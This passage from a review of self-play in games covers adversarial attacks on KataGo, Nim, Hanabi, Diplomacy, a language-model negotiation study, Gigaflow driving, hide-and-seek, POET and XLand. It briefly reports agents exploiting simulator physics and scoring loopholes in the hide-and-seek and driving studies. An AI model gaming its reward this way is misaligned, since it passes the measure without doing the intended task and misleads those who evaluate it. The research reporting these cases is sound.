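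In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network's input includes the moves the rule forbids, so missing information is an unlikely explanation for the blunder. The attack needed 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

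In the nine-round defence, the researchers ran the kind of arms race the wider proposal relies on. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the new defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender learned to beat its latest attacker in over 95% of games and usually beat all the earlier ones too. Measured against the experiment's own attackers, the defence was improving steadily.

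Tseng and colleagues then tested the program against a new attacker that had never played the defenders from the earlier rounds. The new attacker also learned a ring attack. After training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations. When the defender used 4,096, the attacker won only 4% and stopped improving. The nine rounds had made the program harder to beat, but mainly when it could search for longer.

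The last defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might have trouble recognising that stones far apart belong to one ring. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. With twice as many simulations, it still lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attacker. At 512 simulations, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

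In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 23.91% against this mixed network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. Those games came from an attacker built to beat KataGo, so the test doesn't show how well the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

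The defences show that stopping a known attack takes few resources. A robust Go program may still be possible, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce one. The most recent KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't establish how well the version that played Shin would withstand attacks.

### A children's game with a known solution

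In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so researchers can identify a mistake only by finding an opponent who can exploit it. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in March 2026) applies AlphaZero-style training to Nim, a game in which researchers can check every move. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

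Mathematicians have had a complete solution to Nim since 1901. A player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two and counts how often each power appears across all the heaps. If every power appears an even number of times, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, some move makes all the counts even, and that move wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the sums are 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+1 and 8+1, so 8 appears once, 4 twice, 2 once and 1 five times. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2. Then 8 no longer appears, 4 and 2 each appear twice, and 1 appears four times.

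Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is unusually hard for neural networks to learn from examples. If you cover a quarter of a Go board, you can still get a fair idea of who is ahead, but covering even one heap in Nim can remove all information about who is winning. A network normally improves by finding partial clues and refining them, but in Nim partial clues don't help until the whole calculation is right.

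Zhou and Riis trained a separate agent for each of three starting boards, with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They then compared the network's outputs with the known solution.

| Heaps | Counters at the start | Possible positions | Correct forecasts of the winner | Choice of move, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3,840 | 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 36 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Much weaker |
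| 7 | 49 | 645,120 | About 50% | Close to random |

On the seven-heap board, the agent's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose, then stagnated after about 420 rounds of training. Its training errors kept shrinking, so neither measure would have revealed that the agent hadn't learned the rule.

The failures on the smallest board are more surprising because the agent played well on it overall. From the starting position, the network gave 97.9% of its probability to the winning move. But in the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. Search didn't correct the mistake. Of about 4.2 million simulations, roughly nine tried the winning move. In one six-heap position, the network was also wrong but less confident, and search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

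On the seven-heap starting board, two of the winning moves are to take 7 counters from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. After the same 4.2 million simulations, they had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an even spread over the 49 legal moves would have given them. (The paper lists a third winning move, taking 7 counters from the heap of 9, but the rule gives 3.)

Zhou and Riis tested whether parity was the cause by changing one thing at a time. In one test, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. In another, they kept the network but gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the game. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves first, and the network learned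 this within ten rounds.

These controls support the explanation but don't quite prove it. The table forecast the winner about as accurately as the network did, so its advantage was limited to choosing moves. The version with separate heaps is also a much simpler game, in which the same advice works in every position, so success there doesn't show that parity, rather than general difficulty, is the obstacle. Zhou and Riis used a small network and 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and they say they aren't trying to prove that AlphaZero-style methods can't master Nim. Unlike KataGo, a very strong player with a hidden weakness, the seven-heap agent was never superhuman. It is an example of self-play failing to find a rule.

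Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. On a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. After that neither player has any real choice, so a player can become a champion by memorising this one move. But if the number of single-counter heaps is odd, the right move is to take only one counter from the heap of two. An expert therefore has to be able to tell odd from even, a skill that competition from the starting position does not reward.

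They found a milder version of this problem in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, examined more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves that a conventional chess search would typically find almost instantly. One position is little evidence of how common such errors are, but it shows that a very strong program can make them.

### Missing opponents or narrow patterns

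One explanation for these failures is that the programs didn't train against the right opponents. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and consider self-play the likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only an opponent with its own strength and habits may have little reason to explore, which is the danger Tesauro saw in games without chance. If this is right, more varied opponents should fix the weaknesses. Consistent with this, every defence worked against the attacks it trained on, and the new attacker won 4% of its games against the nine-round defender at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, which keeps a population of old policies, or the learning method behind DeepNash might discover the ring attack and train the program to resist it, but they didn't test either.

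Such opponents would take a lot of compute to train. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers took 18 times as much as the defenders. Selecting players by overall record would also tend to remove the ring attacker, which loses to most amateurs, just as it might have removed the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

The other explanation is that networks learn patterns that fit the positions they encounter, and that each new opponent adds only a few more patterns. Wu similarly proposed that KataGo's network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule of thumb that fails on large groups. The nine-round experiment supports this view. The defender trained on a great many rings but failed again when the size of the ring or the stones inside it changed, although those changes make almost no difference to a human player. The comparison network of Ju and colleagues also supports it. That network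 learned from a million games between strong humans and never played against itself, yet the ring attack still had a 70% success rate against it, so self-play can't be the whole cause. Games between strong humans presumably contain few such rings too, and a network may learn little about shapes that are rare in its data.

Both explanations could be partly right, because a network's weaknesses depend on which positions its opponents show it and how far it generalises from them. If it generalises well, a league of moderate size might be enough. If it generalises as poorly as the nine-round defender did, the number of opponents needed would grow with the number of variations on each trick, and Go has practically no limit on those. None of these studies tested this directly by training one Go program against a varied population and another by plain self-play, with the same computing power, and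 then giving new attackers equal resources against each.

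## Games with several players or shared interests

In games with partners, unlike in chess, Go and two-player poker, an agent can play well and still fail because the other players expected it to play differently.

Suppose a company trains self-driving cars by self-play in a simulator with no rule about which side of the road to use. When two cars meet, each scores 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Of the 20 cars in the population, 12 start out keeping right and 8 keeping left. If every car meets every other once, a right-keeping car scores 11 out of 19 and a left-keeping car 7 out of 19. The company replaces the worst four with copies of the best, so 16 cars now keep right, and after one more round all 20 do. A second company uses the same procedure with a different random start, and all 20 of its cars end up keeping left. Cars from the same fleet now always score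 1 when they meet, but cars from different fleets always score 0. Further training within either fleet can't fix this, because every car already has a perfect score there. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't cover games like this one.

### Partners from another training run

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and learn about their own from a limited supply of hints, each naming a colour or a number. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good teams give them extra meanings.

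In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

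Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because 1 is more than 0.9, but two separate runs agree on which one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. Other-play instead trains a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ to maximise

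average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. Since relabelling can swap the nine equal levers but not the tenth, the best choice is now the tenth, which earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. In Hanabi, each agent sees the colours under its own random shuffle during training, so a convention that gives blue a special meaning stops working.

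| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, which ties an agent's decisions more closely to the literal facts. Neither addition much changed the agent's score with its own partner, so a researcher who measured only that score would have missed the difference.

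Other-play requires the researchers to know the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One agent trained with it still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), off-belief learning limits private meanings further by training an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. This self-play agent, taken from earlier work, averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Playing well with other runs of the same method therefore did not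 ensure that it played well with people.

Training a population of agents didn't solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi, but agents from separate runs did not score highly together, and they point out that it was bound to fail in the lever game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. Agents from self-play and population-based training worked well with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. They also did worse with real people, though by a smaller margin.

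A varied pool of training partners can help if its members differ in the right ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent that trained with such a pool but still ruined its partner's tomato soup by adding onions. The pool's partners pursued the highest score in different ways, but none simply preferred tomatoes. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained to handle deliberately different conventions did better in a test with 25 people. In one kitchen, their average score with the agent was higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

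### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines alliances with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All moves happen at once. Every unit has equal strength, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. The support order must match the attack exactly. Researchers mostly study no-press Diplomacy, the version without conversation.

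*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) started with a network trained to imitate about 150,000 human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible moves per turn, too many to find the exact best reply. The method instead samples likely moves for the other players and candidate moves for its own side, then picks the candidate with the best average predicted result. The network learns to imitate the chosen moves, and the cycle repeats. In some versions, the other players' moves are sampled from older networks, as in fictitious play. The resulting agents clearly beat DipNet, an earlier program that only imitated people, but remained fairly exploitable.

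Those agents began with human games, so they don't show where self-play leads on its own. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. On each turn, DORA gathers promising moves, adds small variations that do well against the current mix of moves, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. Its networks learn from the result.

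DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. The humans could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA scored 78% after a correction for luck. An attacker trained against it won 90.5% of games, so DORA, like KataGo, achieved superhuman results but was highly exploitable. It could still clearly handle the game's enormous number of possible moves.

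Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another in the seven-player game, so an equal share of the score is one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, a strong earlier program, combines search with a network trained on human games. The "human-start" agent learns by nearly the same method as DORA but starts with networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
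|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Each of the other agents scored almost zero when it played alone against six DORAs. A single DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots. Against six DipNets, it scored more than an equal share, but less than half of what a single SearchBot scored against them.

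Differences in skill could explain part of this table, but they can't easily explain the results Bakhtin and colleagues got when they repeated the DORA run with a different random seed. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first. If both runs were equally strong and shared the same conventions, each score would be near 14.3%. The two runs had apparently settled on incompatible ways of playing.

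The human-start agent did much better among human-like programs. It did best when the researchers used a fixed copy of the human-trained network to propose moves during training and stopped training early. Further self-play probably made the agent play less like its opponents.

Later agents made closeness to human play part of the objective. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses a search that chooses a policy π to maximise

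expected value − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here the KL penalty used in magnetic mirror descent, with strength λ, keeps the policy near τ, a network that imitates people. The resulting policy plays each move with probability proportional to τ(move) · e^(value/λ). Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the policy plays B about 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.02, about 97%. If τ gives a move zero probability, the policy never plays it, however good it is.

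In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two agents of this kind had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined similar planning with a language model so that it could converse with other players. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These agents were competitive with strong human players, but they had learned the conventions that DORA lacked from human games.

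### One negotiation with three objectives

Diplomacy and Hanabi differ in too many ways to show how the degree of competition affects self-play. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, kept the task fixed and varied only the objective. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages, then privately submit what each will take. If the two claims don't add up to exactly the available items, both score 0. Neither player knows what the items are worth to the other. A player's reward is

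own points + λ · other player's points

with λ = 1 for full cooperation, 0 for the usual mixed game, and −1 for strict competition.

Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 games per round for up to ten rounds. After each round, they trained the model on the dialogues that had scored above average. They were therefore selecting one model's better games rather than the better agents in a population. To test the result, they recruited 60 online workers and collected 1,175 dialogues between people and models.

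| Objective | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

Training failed on the strictly competitive version, where the theory is most favourable. In preliminary tests, the trained model reached no agreement with people in about 95% of games, and it didn't improve against GPT-4, a stronger model.

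This is the opposite of what one would expect, but it is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Under strict competition, a player who claims every item can't lose. If the other player claims anything, there is no deal and both score 0, and if the other claims nothing, the first player gets all the points. This strategy involves no negotiation. Positive scores were also so rare that the researchers trained on agreements worth 0 as well. The model started submitting the other side's share instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still submit matching claims, so they reach agreements with each other but fail with everyone else.

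The gains in the other two versions were real but basic. The model reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8% of games before training and more than 90% afterwards. In the mixed game with people, the link between rounds of training and score disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded games that ended without a deal. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but showed little sign of bargaining better. It also knew English before training, so its human partners could already understand its messages. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may not have been enough for the model to adapt too closely to itself.

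### Six-player poker

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm showed that self-play can produce a superhuman player in a game with more than two sides. Their program, Pluribus, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing copies of itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimization and no data from human games. During matches, it searched ahead, allowing for opponents who might switch between several styles.

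In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won about 4.8 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won about 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both margins are only about two standard errors above zero, but the main test placed a single self-taught agent among players it had not trained with, as did the seven-player test that DORA failed.

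Anthony and colleagues point out that poker has less interaction among many players than you might expect from the number of seats. Players often fold early until only two remain, and the rules forbid collusion. A bet also works without a matching order from another player.

An experiment by MacQueen and Wright supports the idea that the game matters more than the algorithm. They ran counterfactual regret minimization 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi, where one player must signal a hidden hand to the others. Different runs settled on different signals, and players from runs with different signals failed when they played together.

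### Driving

Driving is the most surprising success of self-play, because drivers constantly depend on what others do. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple in which one network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km, it cost under $8,000.

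The researchers chose the components of the reward. Agents gain reward for reaching their goals and for staying centred and aligned in their lanes, and lose it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or braking too sharply. Each agent receives its own random weights on these components. The network receives the weights of the agent it is controlling but not those of the others, so each agent has to drive among others whose priorities it doesn't know. Some are cautious, some are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

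Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three independent benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers considered none of them its fault. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five avoidable. Both benchmarks use roads and situations recorded from human driving, although the policy never trained on human data. But simple rules control much of the surrounding traffic, and each scenario lasts only 8 to 14 seconds, so these tests involve less human behaviour than the use of recorded driving suggests.

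Gigaflow's policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in a simulation where copies of it controlled every road user, with all of them set to prioritise safety. Like the 23.97 in Hanabi, this score measures how well the policy performs with copies of itself.

Self-play may not be essential to the benchmark results. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan using reinforcement learning without self-play, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. CaRL used a thousandth as many training samples as Gigaflow and roughly the same computing power.

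Other researchers have found that scale alone doesn't prepare a self-play driver for traffic unlike the drivers it trained with. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies trained for 100 billion steps still had different collision rates in rule-based traffic than among other self-play drivers, and more training didn't close the gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow's varied reward weights address this problem. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies built on similar ideas performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and exploited the scoring of traffic-light stop lines. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data, much as the later Diplomacy agents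 combined it with human games.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Self-play seems to fail with players it didn't train with when success depends on matching an arbitrary choice and nothing outside the training run settles that choice. The number of players doesn't explain the pattern, since Pluribus played well with six players and ordinary self-play fails in two-player Hanabi. Shared interests don't explain it either, because the negotiating model improved most in the cooperative version.

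In Hanabi, players have to agree on what a hint means, and in Diplomacy, on which unit attacks and which supports it. Self-play can produce many different conventions for these choices. In negotiation, the words already had meanings from human text. In Gigaflow, the map defines the lanes and the reward penalises leaving them, so the cars don't have to develop a convention about which side of the road to use. The policy also trains on mirror images of the maps. Mirroring presumably turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which would prevent the policy from always using the same side, much as other-play prevents Hanabi agents from relying on conventions tied to particular colours.

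This explanation comes from a handful of games and was proposed after their results were known. The comparison between DORA and the human-start agent is its best support in a large game, because the two learned in similar ways from different starting points but got very different results among human-like players.

Varied partners can also keep an agent from depending on a convention, but selection by score tends to remove unusual partners, as it removed the cars that kept left. In the successful experiments, researchers added the variety themselves by shuffling colours, training on different conventions or randomising reward weights, so they had to know in advance which differences between partners would matter. Gigaflow's reward weights make some drivers bolder than others, but nobody has shown that a similar change would help two Diplomacy players who want the same alliance agree on which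 of them should attack.

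## Whether competition in simulated worlds produces general skills

An agent that has learned to push boxes and climb ramps in one game could in principle use the same abilities in another. Simulated physical worlds are therefore a natural place to look for transfer of skills, which board games hardly allow. Researchers have run competitions in such worlds since the 1990s, at first evolving only the competitors and later generating the worlds as well.

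### Early experiments in coevolution

In 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis used simulated evolution to design sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of numbers in order. For three numbers, one network compares the first with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the second again, swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. Hillis also evolved a population of "parasites", sets of test lists that did well when the networks failed to sort them. As the networks improved, the tests shifted towards the lists they still got wrong. This is coevolution, in which two populations evolve and the success of each depends on the other.

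In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and behaviour of creatures in a simulated 3D world by having pairs of them compete for control of a cube. As in Hillis's experiment, the opponents changed but the task stayed the same.

Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack evolved programs for Tron, a game in which each player leaves a wall behind as it moves and loses by crashing into a wall. Training programs against one another produced new candidates, and results against people playing over the internet determined which ones survived. Funes reports in *Adapting to the Real Problem* that some candidates were very good against humans and others very bad, and that their average stayed below the level of the system as a whole. He concludes that self-play alone could not have got past that average, and that selection by human opponents raised the system to expert level. This supports the part of the proposal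 about keeping winners, but the information about which programs to keep came from outside the population.

Coevolution tends to fail in a few recurring ways. The populations can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. One side can also get too far ahead of the other. If Hillis's parasites became so hard that every network failed every test, all the networks would score the same and selection couldn't favour the better ones. Or both sides can settle at a mediocre level. If no Tron program ever tries to cut off its opponent, none of them needs a defence. Human players would probably expose this weakness at once, but games between the programs won't expose it until one of them happens to discover the attack.

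### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how much competition can produce with a fixed task and modern reinforcement learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps, where one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game. After that, the hiders receive 1 point at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents get no points for using boxes or ramps. They all use copies of one network, and training doesn't maintain a population of different agents or remove losers.

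| Stage | New strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
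| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents can ride a box because the simulator lets them push themselves along while standing on the box they are holding. They also exploited other flaws in the simulated physics.

The sequence of strategies depended on a varied arena. With no walls and one agent on each side, training went through only two stages, and in most of these settings the hiders eventually carried boxes as shields. A moving shield may be the best strategy in an open arena, even though it looks like stable mediocrity. Baker and colleagues consider the range of strategies bounded even in the full version, and don't expect more than six stages there.

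All six stages of new behaviour occurred in the same world. To test for transfer, the researchers reset the trained network's final layer and trained the network further on five new tasks with the same kinds of object and the same controls. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and one first trained to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. For the box-counting task, they instead kept the network fixed and trained only a new output layer.

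The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both the exploring network and the network that started from random weights on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order it had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. It did slightly worse than the exploring network at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. It also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than the network that started from random weights.

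That last result is the most damaging, because hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. On the two building tasks, a network from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. Memory improved more steadily, and on the task of locking a box and returning, the sixth-stage network did 20% better than the first-stage one. The researchers suggest that the network could reuse what it had learned about perceiving its surroundings, but not its skills, which were too entangled with the original game. Most of the comparisons rest on three training runs, so the small differences are weak evidence. But the comparisons give no sign that six stages of increasingly clever strategy produced a general ability to build things.

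### Breeding the world along with the agent

If the task stays fixed, better opponents may only make an agent better at that task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that "no amount of co-evolution with a fixed task" will produce a general intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment has to change too, and eventually the reward.

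POET, which they developed at Uber, keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It begins with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then repeats the following steps, though not all of them equally often:

1. Choose courses on which the paired walker already scores at least 200 points, and alter them at random, for example by widening the gaps.
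2. Keep a new course only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Give priority to courses unlike the earlier ones, and drop the oldest when there are too many.
3. Train every walker on its own course.
4. Try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues took three of the hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch, with five attempts per course. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points, but the best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. A walker that had learned a different way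 of moving on another course could avoid getting stuck like this.

The researchers call the fourth step transfer, but both courses are part of the training run, so success there isn't evidence that a walker can handle tasks outside training. POET does show that training on other problems along the way can solve a problem on which direct training gets stuck.

POET can also vary its courses only within fixed limits. Five features describe each course (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness), and each has a maximum value. Altering these features can never produce a door or a second walker to compete with. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that applying the original method to any new domain would in effect mean redesigning it.

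POET also relies on score limits that people chose to keep its courses from becoming too hard. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that tries to learn the right difficulty instead. A purely hostile generator tends to set impossible tasks, such as mazes with the goal walled off, so PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, which is on the generator's side. The agent that the researchers actually want to train is the protagonist. The generator tries to maximise

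regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for reaching the goal. If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0, and in an empty room both score 1. The generator earns nothing in either case. It earns 1 point only from a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the generator has to find a harder one.

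Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that outcomes divide clearly into success and failure. The proof measures regret against the best possible policy, but the antagonist that stands in for that policy during training is itself learning and may fall short of it. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, the generator gets no reward for it, just as if it were impossible.

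Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than agents trained in random worlds or in worlds from a purely adversarial generator. This is evidence of transfer to new layouts, not to new kinds of task.

PAIRED is also limited by a fixed game, because the protagonist is still playing one larger zero-sum game against the antagonist and the environment generator. Once there is no world in which the antagonist does better than the protagonist, the generator's reward no longer favors one world over another. People also decide which features of the world the generator can change. Generating environments therefore raises the limit from the best play in one game to the best play across all the worlds the generator can produce, which is a large improvement only if those worlds vary widely.

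### XLand

DeepMind made the range of tasks much larger with XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that combine a generated 3D landscape, up to three players and a goal for each player. The goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near an opponent, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is "see the opponent" and the other's is "the opponent does not see me". The games range from pure competition to full cooperation. A player earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is true, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

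Of all the experiments in simulated worlds, XLand's training comes closest to the full proposal. It used a population of agents, each with a filter that chose its training tasks. To judge a proposed task, the system ran ten games with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. One possible filter would accept a task only if

- the agent beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten games, so the task wasn't too hard;
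- the agent never scored more than 450, so it hadn't already mastered the task;
- the random policy averaged less than 5, so the task wasn't trivial.

Population-based training then tuned the filters. In the later stages of training, the system chose which agents to copy by comparing the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their results across tasks. It didn't use average scores because an agent can have a high average and still fail completely at many tasks. One agent could replace another only if it was at least as good at all three percentiles and better at one or more, so a few excellent results weren't enough. The researchers repeated the process for five generations. The best agent of each generation helped to teach the next one and joined its pool of opponents and partners.

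The test tasks used worlds and games kept out of training. The final agent scored in 95% of them, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. This is a low bar, since it takes only one point in a two-minute game. A stricter measure compared the agent with an estimate of the best play by other trained agents. The agent's median score was 112% of that estimate, and its 10th percentile was 82%. These figures don't measure how the agent compares with humans.

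Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything in training. The agent could play capture the flag and hide-and-seek without having trained on either. In one task, it had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the training worlds ruled out. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers leave open whether it was looking for a way up or just moving objects around because it had no better idea.

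The agent failed at several of these tasks. When an object lay across a chasm, it fell in and got stuck; the training worlds had never contained a place it couldn't leave. It could sometimes build one ramp, but not the several it needed to climb more than one floor. It also failed to lead another player onto a particular floor, even though that player was following it.

The researchers then trained the agent for another 30 minutes on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks. They compared the results with those of an agent trained from random weights for the same amount of time.

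| Agent | Average score, as a share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| Random weights, then 30 minutes on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent with no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent, then 30 minutes on the task | 77% |

On most of these tasks, the agent trained from scratch never scored. The XLand agent learned to control where the other player went. Earlier training helped far more in XLand than in hide-and-seek, where it gave at best a slight advantage.

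### Learning a new task within minutes

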